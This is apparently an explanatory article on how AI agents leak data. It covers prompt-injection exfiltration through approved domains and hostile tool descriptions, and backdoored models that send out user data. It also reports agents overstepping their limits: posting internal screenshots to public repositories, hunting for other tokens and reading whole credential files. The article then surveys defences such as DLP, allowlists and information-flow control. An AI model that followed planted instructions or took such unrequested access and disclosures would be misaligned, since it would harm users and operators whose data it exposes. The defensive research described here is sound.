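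The demonstration used no bug in the connector, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* also reports. Invariant Labs therefore argued that GitHub couldn't solve the problem just by patching its server, and advised operators to restrict an agent to one repository per session. Under that rule, the agent could still have read the planted issue but not the private repositories. But the rule would also block legitimate work across two repositories, such as copying a fix from a private project into a public one. Invariant Labs sells software that enforces rules of this kind, so it had a commercial interest in the advice, though the demonstration doesn't depend on the product.

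### The approved address

Claude runs code for users inside a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, and Anthropic limits which internet domains that machine can contact. In October 2025 the default setting, "Package managers only", allowed the machine to contact the services from which programmers download standard software. It also allowed the address that programs use to access Anthropic's models.

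Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, noticed that this address accepts file uploads as well as requests to a model. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* explains that each upload goes to the account whose key was used. Rehberger planted instructions in a document. When a user asked Claude to analyse it, Claude saved the user's latest conversation to a file and uploaded the file with the attacker's key. The attacker could then open the file from their own Anthropic account. Claude refused several versions of the instructions before Rehberger found one that worked reliably.

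Rehberger reported the flaw on 25 October. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope, calling the flaw a model safety issue, but acknowledged five days later that this had been a mistake. The flaw was still open in January 2026, when Anthropic released Cowork, an agent for everyday office work. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* came out two days later.

In PromptArmor's demonstration, the victim connected a folder of confidential property files to Cowork, then uploaded a Word document. The document appeared to contain helpful instructions for real-estate work but also had planted text too small and pale to notice. When the victim asked for an analysis, the agent uploaded a loan estimate, with financial figures and partial social security numbers, to the attacker's account. Cowork never asked for human approval.

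That demonstration used Claude Haiku, a smaller model. In a separate test, PromptArmor got Claude Opus 4.5 to send out customer records by the same route, although it describes that model as more resilient to planted instructions. One success doesn't establish how often Opus 4.5 would comply.

The agent had used its permission to run commands and the virtual machine's permission to contact Anthropic. The network check treated Anthropic as the recipient (r in Dong and colleagues' test), but the data went to whoever owned the key.

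Anthropic has since added a proxy inside the virtual machine that all such requests must pass through (InfoQ, 2026). The proxy accepts only that machine's own session token, so it blocks code that presents someone else's key. Rehberger had proposed a similar fix in October, in which the sandbox would let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. InfoQ concludes that approving a domain opens up every function a program can reach through it. A list of approved domains did stop every attempt in one of Lan and colleagues' tests, but the attacker's domain in that test was clearly an outside one. In both EchoLeak and Cowork, the data left through a domain that the vendor had approved.

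Outsiders can also get their text in through the user. Forkast describes a test from Anthropic's account of its containment work, in which the user gave the agent the harmful instruction. The agent read a file of cloud credentials and sent it to an outside address in 24 of 25 tries. An outsider who persuades an employee to paste in a few lines may therefore not need to hide anything. Training a model to distrust web pages won't help, because the instruction comes from the user. Anthropic writes that "any probabilistic defense has a non-zero miss rate", and it puts most of its engineering effort into limiting what the agent can reach.

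### When the tool or the model is hostile

In the product cases, the outsider used the operator's own tools against the operator. An outsider can also supply the tool by publishing it in an online directory, where a user may install it for their agent because its description sounds useful.

Jia and colleagues start from two practical limits on a hostile tool. The agent has to choose it from the tools available, and the tool generally receives only what the model writes into its arguments. To steal a conversation, the attacker must get the model to copy the conversation into those arguments. The attacker can do this only through the tool's name and description, which the model reads when it decides what to call.

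Jia and colleagues trained a language model to write those descriptions, using 800 simulated users. The model scored higher when the agent chose the tool and when the arguments closely matched the private context. Like the memo in Dong and colleagues' experiment, the resulting descriptions present the extra data as something the job requires, and they contain no obvious order to steal anything.

A target agent running Qwen-3-8B, the model used to train the attack, chose the hostile tool for 86% to 92% of 200 new simulated users. The attack also worked on models not used in training. The table shows how often commercial models chose the tool, by the type of data its description was meant to extract.

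| Model | User's request | Conversation history | List of installed tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 60% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-5-mini | 81% | 65% | 66% |
| GPT-5.1 | 71% | 67% | 85% |

Once a model had chosen the tool, it usually sent it most of the data the attacker wanted. The arguments GPT-5.1 passed to the tool scored 0.95 out of 1 for word-by-word similarity to the user's request and 0.91 for similarity to the conversation history.

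The test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 used Claude Code, a real product, and put one hostile tool in a set of 20. Claude chose that tool in 22 of 100 cases, and the arguments it passed to the tool scored 0.77 for similarity. This doesn't show that Claude is safer than GPT-5.1, because the hostile tool was chosen less often when there were more tools to choose from, and the simulated users in the attack's training had only three to five legitimate tools each. All the users were fictional, and the experiments assume the hostile tool is already installed. Jia and colleagues measured what the models put into the arguments and left the sending to methods others had already published.

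Jia and colleagues ran four detectors, which operators might use to screen such tools before installation, on 200 hostile tool descriptions and 200 harmless ones. The detectors missed 97% to 100% of the hostile descriptions. They wrongly flagged at most 2% of the harmless ones, but mainly because they hardly flagged anything. The detectors look for text that reads like a planted command, and the hostile descriptions read like ordinary product documentation.

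Training models to resist planted instructions had mixed results. The unmodified Llama-3-8B chose the hostile tool in 34% to 67% of cases. Two of the trained versions chose it in only 6% to 10%, while a third did no better than the original. Jia and colleagues attribute the improvement to weaker tool use in general. That is hard to test on this model, because even the original picked the correct tool only 18% of the time without an attack.

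An attacker can tamper with the model itself. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, consider an attacker who takes an open model, which anyone can download and modify, and trains a backdoor into it. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when triggered. The attacker then offers the model to the public as a specialist assistant, for example for people who care for relatives with dementia. The triggers are words those users would naturally type, such as the name of a common medicine.

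When the trigger appears, the model uses one tool to read what the agent has stored about the user. It then encodes the data and uses a second tool to send it in a web request that looks like a search for documentation. The agent normally has both tools, and the user still gets a helpful reply. Nobody has to plant any text while the agent is working, so a filter that checks incoming pages for hostile instructions finds none when the leak happens.

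Zhang and Pei call the attack Back-Reveal and tested it on three open models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. In every configuration, more than 94% of questions containing a trigger caused the model to read data and send it out. With triggers of two or more words, at most 0.3% of ordinary questions did so. The models' scores on a general test of conversation fell by less than 1%, so an operator who tried one before adopting it would probably notice nothing wrong.

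These tests used synthetic user data in a closed environment. Zhang and Pei also estimate how much more an attacker could collect by returning search results that steer the conversation towards personal details. They calculated those figures from the success rates of separate steps, assuming that the user keeps answering, and describe them as an upper bound. The basic leak needs only one exchange if the agent has both stored personal data and a web tool that can contact any server. Zhang and Pei consider that combination common among agents that people run themselves on downloaded models. Centrally hosted services with strict lists of approved connections are less exposed.

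## How does data leak when nobody attacks?

The shop's agent told the courier about a customer's card disputes even though no attacker was involved. Leaks like this commonly happen because the agent sends more than the task needs, reads a whole file to find one value, or takes a step the user never intended.

All three go against data minimisation, which *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) defines as an agent using potentially sensitive information only if the task requires it. An agent needs its user's social security number to file a tax return, for example, but not to order groceries.

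### More than the task needs

*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) records a case in which a user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to check a to-do list and send a quick message with what remained to Nora, who wanted a status update. The agent went back and forth between the list and Nora's message thread for 13 steps, then sent her all twelve items. Under the experiment's rules, four of them should have stayed private: the plumber, the vet, the dry-cleaner and a contact at an outside company.

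The agent's behaviour is partly defensible, because the user asked it to send the remaining items and none had been ticked off. A human assistant would probably still have left out the vet, because people asking for a status update seldom want to know about a colleague's pets. Classing those four items as private is a judgement about norms, and Goel and Gurevych acknowledge that such judgements vary between cultures, organisations and users.

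A free-text field, like the marketing company's `notes`, makes it easier to send too much data. *ArguShield* (Fu and Fu, 2026), which proposes a gate for tool arguments, cites a count in which 36.9% of 2,344 tool specifications written for OpenAI's GPTs had at least one loosely defined text field, such as notes or context.

Models also have trouble judging how little private information a task needs. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) defines the minimum as the least private information a prompt can reveal while still getting a useful answer. Even frontier models struggled to predict that minimum, although the more capable ones could give useful answers with less private information. A model may therefore fail to predict that it can do a task without someone's income.

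### What the benchmarks found

Researchers measure needless disclosure by giving an agent an ordinary task and some private data, after deciding which items the task requires. In *AgentLeak* (2026), for example, the median scenario has 29 private fields, and the median task needs three.

*PrivacyLens* (2024) was an early test of what models disclose when they act. Neither larger models nor better prompts stopped the leaks. GPT-4 carried out every step except the last, and the other models supplied only the final action, so the results may not reflect how those models behave when they carry out the whole task.

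Zharmagambetov and colleagues had agents carry out 246 tasks on working copies of a shopping site, a forum like Reddit, and the code-sharing site GitLab. Each task came with an invented document, such as a chat or an email thread, that mixed useful information with private details. In one task, the agent had to comment on a code change that two colleagues had discussed. It approved the change as asked, but its comment also mentioned one colleague's upcoming absence.

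The leak rates were 36.2% for GPT-4o, 45.9% for GPT-4o mini, 25.2% for GPT-4 Turbo, about 12% for two Llama models and 9.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A prompt with worked examples lowered them all to between 6% and 18%, though the agents completed slightly fewer tasks. Those models are old now, but the differences between types of task are still informative. Without that prompt, at least one model leaked in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a forum post, but in only one of the 26 that involved adding a product to a wish list. An agent that has to write several sentences has more opportunities to include something it shouldn't.

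Zharmagambetov and colleagues also asked the models whether sharing the private details was acceptable, and concluded that the answers made models look more careful than they were. The table behind that conclusion appears to list task-completion scores where the privacy scores should be. With the privacy scores from the paper's main results, GPT-4o still did much worse when acting as an agent (63.8%) than when questioned (91.5%), but both Llama models did better when acting. Questioning a model is therefore a poor substitute for running it as an agent, and can make it look either more or less careful than it is.

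Goel and Gurevych tested 15 newer agents on 117 scenarios in a simulated workspace with a calendar, messages, a to-do list and three other apps. In the main test, the agent read the contents of the apps as text and wrote only the final message, note or calendar event. The table gives results for six of the 15. The last column excludes refusals, because a model that refuses the task can't leak much.

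| Model | Included what the task required | Leaked | Refused | Leaked when it attempted the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 13.7% | 1.7% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 41.9% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% | 46.2% | 15.4% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.1% | 82.9% | 2.6% | 85.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 78.6% | 91.5% | 0.0% | 91.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% | 98.3% | 0.0% | 98.3% |

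Of the 15 agents tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best at completing the task and also leaked the most, so an operator can't use task scores to choose a careful agent. Twelve of the 15 leaked in more than half of the scenarios, and the average leak rate was 67.9%. That average is a poor guide to ordinary office use, because the scenarios are much harder than a normal day's requests. An automated search favoured scenarios in which trial agents completed the task and leaked something. Goel and Gurevych advise readers to use the rates only to compare agents.

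Even the best agent did worse in a live version of the workspace. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 6 of the 14 runs where it produced a message or other output, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 8 of 10. Most of the 50 live runs ended without any such output, often because the agent ran out of steps. These samples are too small for precise rates, but they are no evidence that the text-only test exaggerated the problem.

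Fu and Fu found a similar pattern in structured tool calls. They wrote 120 tasks in travel, shopping and healthcare, and marked each private value as one the agent could send, should ask about or should withhold. Without protection, four models from DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and Qwen completed 96% of the tasks. They also sent, without asking, roughly 80% of the values they should have withheld or asked about. That figure includes some values a user would have approved, so not all of the disclosures were needless.

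In a separate check on 123 of Zharmagambetov and colleagues' tasks, Fu and Fu recorded a leak in 79.7%. This is far above the 2025 rates, but it doesn't show that models have become less careful, because Fu and Fu used different scoring and only half of the tasks.

An agent can also disclose a user's information through its clicks and scrolling on a website. In *SPILLage*, Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) gave agents 180 shopping tasks on the live Amazon and eBay sites and recorded 1,080 runs. In their example, a user needs glucose test strips and has emails that mention a divorce. If the agent clicks on a product labelled "Divorce Party", the shop can record the click. Disclosures through clicks and scrolling outnumbered those through typed text by five to one. The agents ran on older OpenAI models, and another language model judged what a shop could infer, so the exact ratio is less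 certain than the existence of the problem.

Instructing an agent to consider privacy reduced leaks in two experiments, but task completion fell in one and rose in the other. Fu and Fu's privacy instruction cut unapproved disclosures to 8% or less, but task completion fell from 93–100% to 48–87%, depending on the model and the set of tasks. Goel and Gurevych instead made the agent state who the recipient was and what would be appropriate for that recipient before it wrote anything. Across three models, leaks in attempted tasks fell from 51.7% to 16.2%, while completion rose from 63.2% to 86.3%. Naming the recipient may help because it gives the model a reason to include some facts as well as to omit others, though the two experiments differed in more than the wording of their instructions.

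In Roh and colleagues' shopping tasks, privacy instructions didn't solve the problem and sometimes made it worse. But when the experimenters removed irrelevant details about the user before the agent started, task success rose by up to 17.9%, so giving an agent less information doesn't necessarily make it less useful.

### A whole file for one token

The second cause of leaks is common in programming, where a single file often holds the passwords for several systems. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a case that the security vendor NordLayer reported in November 2026. A quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed changes to a program. The project's instructions directed the assistant to get a GitLab access token (a string of characters that lets a program use an account) from a configuration file. The file also held passwords for live systems, a token for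 the company's human resources system, and credentials for a business intelligence service.

The assistant read the whole file in 10 sessions over three weeks, and each time its contents went to an outside AI service. It didn't have to email or upload anything for this to happen. The model receives every tool result, and this one ran on the provider's servers, so the act of reading the file also sent it out of the company. Two ordinary commands show how little it would have taken to send less (the names are invented):

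```
cat .env                       returns every line of the file
grep '^GITLAB_TOKEN=' .env     returns only the line with the token
```

The second command would have kept the production passwords on the engineer's machine, though the provider would still have received the GitLab token. Having ordinary software hold the token and add it to requests would be safer, because the model would never receive it. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey of security in AI-assisted programming, lists such arrangements among the open research problems.

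At one point, the assistant was working in a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, so it fetched all of the computer's environment variables (settings that programs can read) and exposed more passwords. *GapLeak* (2026) describes the same tendency in web agents, which turn to more sensitive sources when they lack information. Its experiments also used a manipulated website to extract the data, but the NordLayer leak happened without one. Instructing an agent to use less data is a weak safeguard if it can still access the rest.

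In one session, the assistant acknowledged that it had leaked secrets and recommended replacing them, though operators can't count on such admissions. NordLayer observed the sessions with its product AI Scout, so it has a commercial interest in publicising them. TechRadar names neither the affected company nor the assistant, and reports no misuse of the passwords. The affected company may have trusted the AI provider with its code, but the review required one token at most and had nothing to do with the human resources system.

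An agent can also leak data when the user asks for a summary. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) includes a task in which the user asks the agent to describe a project's configuration in a shared document and email the link to the operations team. The agent reads a file that contains credentials and writes the summary. It may keep the credentials out of its reply to the user but still put them in the document.

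Agent software can also save secrets in unexpected places. When a developer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again" in Claude Code, the program saves the approved command, including any password in it, to a settings file in the project folder. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Apiiro found 104,185 copies of these files in public GitHub repositories. According to GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file*, 1,122 of them, or about 1%, contained at least one secret. The secrets included the owner password for a database of medical records. In 539 of 1,105 affected repositories, Claude had co-written the commit that changed the file.

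### Initiative nobody asked for

An agent can also leak data while getting around an obstacle. Programmers often attach screenshots to a pull request so that reviewers can see what has changed. GitHub lets people do this in a browser, but agents usually work from the command line, which lacks this option. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026) reports that some agents put the images in public repositories instead. Glow Labs, the research group of a security company, found more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations.

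At one large manufacturer, an employee asked an agent to verify a fix to an internal billing screen. The agent created a public repository in the employee's personal account and posted screenshots that showed a utility company's billing records. Glow Labs reproduced this behaviour in a test with a Minesweeper game, using Claude Opus 5, a newer model than the Claude models in the benchmarks above. According to the reasoning quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations*, the test agent looked for somewhere else to host its images because GitHub can't display images from a private repository in a pull request. The agent was right about this limitation but didn't ask whether the images could be public.

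Such a solution can spread among agents. At one software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved it as a reusable skill within a week and uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings.

In *When your AI agent publishes internal data*, Olejnik describes an agent whose job was to publish analyses of current events on a public website. The agent apparently also had access to a security firm's internal platform. It found a relevant analysis there and published an assessment based on it, crediting the source correctly.

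Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this kind of behaviour overeager, meaning that the agent understands the user's goal and tries to help, but goes further than the user would approve. In one example adapted from the company's internal log of such incidents, an agent tried to share a script for debugging by posting it on GitHub's public snippet service. In another, an agent got an authentication error and began searching the computer for other tokens it could use.

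### When does an internal transfer count as a leak?

Anthropic's log also has an entry for a model that uploaded an engineer's GitHub authentication token to an internal compute cluster, a group of computers that staff use for large jobs. As far as the entry shows, nothing left the company, so an operator that counts data as lost only when it leaves the network would have recorded no loss.

That definition is too narrow for a token. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) points out that such secrets work from anywhere, and often permit far more and last far longer than the task requires. If other people or programs on the cluster could read the token, they might have been able to change code in the engineer's name.

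*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026), a study of add-on packages for agents, offers a better test. It defines a leak as any exposure of a credential, intentional or not, to a recipient or channel that the package's stated function neither declares nor requires. By that definition, the upload could be a leak even though the company owns the cluster. If the engineer's job had to download private code, it needed some credential, preferably a short-lived one that gave access only to that code. If the job didn't need the token, the upload was a leak, and the engineer should replace the token even if nobody is known to have read it.

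Anthropic's entry doesn't cover who could read the token or what the job required, so we can't settle the case completely. But the company attributes the upload to initiative that the user didn't intend, which makes it hard to argue that the task called for it.

The same reasoning applies to personal data. An internal transfer is a leak if it gives a person or program access to sensitive data they didn't need for the task. *ToolPrivacyBench* (Hu, Liu et al., 2026) applied a similar rule to 2,150 simulated business workflows with no attacker. For example, a patient's symptom could go into the clinical record, but not into a payment tool or a handoff message to another team. On the 1,150 workflows written for the benchmark, nine agents scored between 92 and 98 out of 100 for completing the work, but they disclosed forbidden facts in about 51% of the opportunities they had to do so in tickets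 and about 35% in handoffs.

If an operator enforces such a rule too strictly, a ticket may lack background that a colleague needs to take it over. But the operator still has to decide who counts as an insider for each kind of data. The classifier that Anthropic built in response to its incidents trusts only the current code repository by default, and users can add other services. If a user added the entire cluster, a check that looked only at that boundary would not flag the token.

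### Why looking for attackers isn't enough

Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous: overeagerness, an honest mistake, prompt injection, and a model pursuing its own goal. Only prompt injection requires text from an attacker, so even a perfect filter for planted instructions can miss every leak in this section.

In the NordLayer case, the project's instructions directed the assistant to the configuration file. The assistant was doing a job an employee had given it, and the data went to the AI service it ran on. A search for hostile text, a stolen account or a suspicious destination would have found little. Nora was the person the user had named, and programmers normally send things to GitHub. Anthropic similarly observes that overeager actions are hard to catch because they look like reasonable problem-solving.

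Tools that search for exposed secrets can find leaks that no attacker caused, but they can miss an ordinary password in the middle of a command, as Cybernews reports about the Claude Code files. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* says that scanners examine stored files, but an agent may leak a secret in temporary output that nobody saves.

Some defences against attackers also help prevent accidental leaks, because they apply whatever the agent's reason for acting. A rule that stops agents from creating public repositories would have prevented the leak at the manufacturer, but not the message to Nora. A check would have to compare the twelve items on the list with what Nora needed to know to catch that message.

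## What can fixed rules on data flow stop?

An operator can write rules that ordinary software applies to every tool call, regardless of why the model made the call. The simplest rules depend only on the outgoing text. Stricter ones also depend on its destination, source or purpose, and they usually block more legitimate work too.

### Searching for patterns

Many companies already run software of this kind, called data loss prevention (DLP). IT Brew's *Is data leak prevention built for AI?* describes products that monitor email, staff computers and cloud storage, and send an alert when sensitive data leaves without authorisation. Traditional DLP relies heavily on matching patterns, such as the format of a card number.

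Lan and colleagues tried two pattern filters on their small agent. The keyword filter blocked web addresses containing words such as "password", "token" or "secret". The other filter looked for access keys and scored each value in the web address by its Shannon entropy:

```
H = − Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ
```

Here, pᵢ is the fraction of the value's characters that are character i. H is zero for a string of identical characters and rises as the characters become more varied. The filter blocked any value that was longer than 10 characters and had an H above 4, because typical keys have an H between 4.5 and 5.5.

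A value with n characters can score at most log₂ n. Any password of 16 characters or fewer therefore scores at most 4 and passes, as does a secret sent in four-character pieces. The paper's example key, SECRET_API_KEY_12345, scores only 3.85, so the entropy filter as described would let it through. The shop's data would pass both filters, since "two card disputes" scores about 3.6 and contains none of the forbidden words. The entropy filter would also block some harmless requests, because a long search query in ordinary English can score above 4.

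No data reached the attacker in 30 runs with either filter, but this is weak evidence that the filters work. Without any defence, the model tried to send the secret in every run. It tried in only 23.3% of runs with the keyword filter and in none with the entropy filter. A filter that inspects finished calls shouldn't change how often the model tries to send the secret. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking values when the entropy check is active, but they don't explain how it would know about the check.

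Companies report limited success with DLP in general. Cloud Security Alliance's *DLP in the AI Era* (2026) reports an October survey of 433 IT and security professionals. Among respondents who had lost data, only 16% said that DLP had blocked their most significant incident before the data left. According to IT Brew, DLP caught just over a third of incidents after the data had left.

The 16% comes from a question about one serious incident per respondent, and it covered only respondents who had lost data. IT Brew describes the figure as a share of all detections, but leaks that DLP stopped routinely would seldom qualify, so it can't serve as a general blocking rate. The survey was also a collaboration with Jazz, a DLP vendor that promotes its product as a replacement for rule-based DLP and so benefits from a low figure.

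Only 29% of the survey's respondents could routinely produce a 30-day report of the sensitive data sent to generative AI tools, the same channel through which the coding assistant sent a whole configuration file to its AI provider. The Cloud Security Alliance also found that false alarms and pressure from the business limit how strictly companies enforce DLP. This is a real drawback, although the survey didn't count the work that DLP interrupted.

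### Lists of allowed destinations

A list of allowed destinations checks only the address, not the content. Lan and colleagues compared such a list with several other defences, running each one 30 times against instructions planted in the body of a page.

| Defence | Runs in which data reached the attacker |
|---|---|
| None | 30 of 30 |
| Standing instruction never to obey web content | 20 of 30 |
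| Tags marking web content as untrusted data | 30 of 30 |
| Both the instruction and the tags | 17 of 30 |
| List of allowed domains | 0 of 30 |
| Filter for suspicious web addresses | 0 of 30 |

The list was bound to succeed in this test because the attacker's server, evil-collector.net, was not among its four domains. The model tried to contact that server in every run, and the software refused every time. The test was also easy for the filter for suspicious addresses, which blocked paths containing words such as "collect" and "steal", because the paper's example attack uses a path with "collect" in it. Even so, the comparison strongly favours controls outside the model. The model obeyed the planted text in more than half of the runs with both written warnings, but obeying it had no effect when the software refused the request.

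Lan and colleagues didn't measure how many ordinary tasks the list would have prevented. That number must depend heavily on the agent's job. A support agent that writes only to couriers would lose little, whereas one that researches new suppliers on the open web could do almost nothing if limited to four domains.

The Cowork attack showed that an allowed destination can still receive stolen data, because the list approves domains, not the accounts that receive the data. An attacker can also break into a legitimate site or use an open redirect, a page on a trusted site that forwards visitors to any address. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a system permits email at all, a planted instruction can put sensitive data in a plausible email.

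Asking the user to approve every request would close some of these gaps, but Lan and colleagues doubt that most users could judge whether a request described as "connectivity verification" is genuine. They suggest instead tracking where data came from. A four-character piece of a secret looks harmless, but the software could still block it if it had recorded that text from an untrusted page led the agent to send it.

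### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control develops this idea. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* reduces it to three steps: label the data an agent takes in, carry those labels over to anything the agent derives from it, and check the labels before each tool call. An integrity label marks data as untrusted if an outsider could have written it, and as trusted otherwise. A confidentiality label can list the people who may read the data.

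In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Marco is curious about the figures but isn't authorised to see them yet.

1. The software labels Priya's email with its permitted readers, {Alex, Priya}.
2. It labels Marco's email {Alex, Marco}.
3. The agent reads both and drafts a reply to Marco. The software can't tell which email influenced which sentence, so it allows only the readers common to both lists: {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}.
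4. The agent tries to send the draft to Marco. He isn't a permitted reader, so the software stops the call or asks Alex to approve it.

If Priya had copied Marco into her email, the draft's readers would have been {Alex, Marco}, and the agent could have sent it without asking. The check works even when there is no attacker, and it doesn't search the draft for figures, so rewording the figures wouldn't get them past it. But it also stops the agent from sending Marco "I'll get back to you next week" without asking, because a harmless draft written after reading both emails has the same label.

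*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) sets out two rules that use these labels. The permitted-flow rule stopped the email to Marco. The trusted-action rule allows a call only if the model decided to make it without any untrusted text in its context. An agent that has read a stranger's email therefore can't transfer money on its own, even if the email contains no planted instruction.

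How an operator combines the rules strongly affects accidental leaks. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, let an agent send data out if the call satisfies either rule. If the context contains only trusted text, no outsider can have prompted the disclosure, and Costa and colleagues say the system can assume the disclosure was intentional. Microsoft's sample policy for sending chat messages is based on the same assumption.

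That assumption fails for the shop. The employee's request and the order record both come from inside the company, so the software could reasonably treat them as trusted. The email with the card disputes would then go through, although the courier has no right to see the disputes. If the shop required both rules, the software would stop that email, but once the model had read the whole record, the software would also stop an email containing only the delivery address.

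### What CaMeL and FIDES achieved

FIDES, a system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, reduces this problem by hiding data from the model. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the current context, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. In the shop, the courier could be allowed to read the delivery address but not the note about disputes. The model would tell the software to put the address variable in the email, and the software would fill in the value. Since the model would never have read the note, the note couldn't affect the email's label. FIDES's design allows it to hide confidential data in this way, but its experiments hid only untrusted data.

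When a task requires reading the hidden text, FIDES can pass it to a separate model that has no tools and store the answer in another variable. If the main model needs the answer to choose its next step, FIDES can restrict it to yes or no. For example, the separate model might report whether an email contains a meeting request, then extract the details for a calendar entry without showing them to the main model. A yes-or-no answer is too short to contain a planted command, though the email's author can still influence the answer.

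Debenedetti and colleagues' CaMeL separates the two models further. One model writes a plan from the user's request in a restricted form of Python. The other processes untrusted data and has no tools. An interpreter carries out the plan, tracks where each value came from, and checks the rules before each tool call. A planted line could change a recipient's address in a retrieved document, but the check should stop private data from being sent to the new address.

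*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks, while completing a comparable share of tasks. But Kolluri and colleagues cite CaMeL and FIDES as evidence that such defences can reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. They also note that CaMeL's plan can't depend on what its tools return, which rules out a request such as "do whatever is on today's to-do list".

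Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals, and reported both security and task completion. The completion rates in the table come from runs without an attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace tasks | Travel tasks | Banking tasks | Slack tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
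| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Adding the checks to an ordinary agent was enough to stop every attack, but the agent then completed fewer tasks. FIDES recovers some of that loss, raising the simple average completion rate across the four environments from 42% to 50%, still far below the ordinary agent's 84% without checks. When the environments are weighted by their number of tasks, FIDES falls about 30 percentage points short of the agent without checks, close to Kolluri and colleagues' figure.

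The zeros partly depend on human judgement. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with checks, but Costa and colleagues rejected all three after inspecting the runs. The cases they rejected across the agents included attacks that the checks had blocked, messages that the rules allowed, and planted text that changed an output's wording but not the agent's actions. The zeros therefore mean that no attack broke the rules as written.

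FIDES failed many tasks by design. Banking tasks often ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the trusted-action rule is meant to prevent. Other tasks failed because GPT-4o confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. With o1, the completion rate for travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%, so newer models would probably fail fewer tasks through such mistakes. They still couldn't complete the tasks that the rules are meant to block unless someone approved the calls.

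Kolluri and colleagues think that the usual comparison treats these systems unfairly. An agent without such rules normally asks a person before it does anything consequential, yet its benchmark score assumes that the person always agrees. They therefore measure the share of tasks an agent completes with at most k requests for approval:

```
TCR@k = tasks completed with at most k approvals / all tasks
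```

By this measure, labels can reduce a person's workload, because the software requests approval only for calls it can't clear. On AgentDojo, a basic agent with labels needed up to 1.5 times fewer approvals than one without, and completed just as many tasks. Kolluri and colleagues' own agent, Prudentia, is also given the labels and rules, so it can take them into account when planning. Without any approvals, it completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES.

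Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a whole document. If an email contains ten jobs, the user can vouch for the email once instead of approving ten calls. This would save time, but if the user missed an instruction planted in the email, the software would treat that instruction as trusted. The approval figures come from runs without attacks and are calculated as if a person would approve every flagged call in a successful run, so they don't measure how often people would make that mistake.

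Some leaks get past the labels even without a mistaken approval. The rules restrict direct flows of data but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. If the shop's agent emails a debt collector only about customers who have missed a payment, the collector learns of the missed payment simply by receiving the email. Preventing such leaks completely would mean blocking almost every outward call after the agent had read anything private, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

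Their guarantees also assume that the model, the user's messages and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, so they don't cover backdoored models, harmful text that a user pastes in, or hostile tools.

The labels can also be wrong. Microsoft and GitHub label everything from a private repository as trusted, including any customer bug report an employee copies there. The version in GitHub's command-line agent is experimental and doesn't yet cover every tool.

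### A check on purpose

A list of permitted readers doesn't specify what they may use the data for. The shop's outside marketing company might need a customer's income bracket for a payment plan but has no right to it for a garden furniture campaign. With reader labels alone, the company can get the bracket for both purposes or for neither.

Dong and colleagues built a prototype gate, which they call a reference monitor, that takes purpose into account. The operator registers each tool with its destination and the fields it may use. The current task supplies the purpose, and each protected value has a record of its source and permitted uses. The gate ignores claims of authority in documents or in the model's own text, so a memo from a supposed compliance lead has no effect on its decision.

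Before a call runs, the gate searches every argument for protected values and checks whether each match is allowed for that purpose, destination and field. It would find "£20,000–£30,000" in the marketing notes and stop the call. It can also detect derived values that the operator has registered. If the shop's software turns an income of $175,000 into the tier "premium", the gate can allow that word in a financing request but block it in a marketing one.

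Dong and colleagues measured the gate's effect only by replaying 12 existing synthetic sessions. The gate blocked all 12 calls that copied a prohibited profile. In a second check with mixed permissions, it blocked all nine prohibited calls and let all three authorised ones through. Dong and colleagues say that these checks show that the mechanism works but don't estimate how effective it would be on new calls. They outline a comparison with eight other defences but don't report results for it, and they don't measure task completion.

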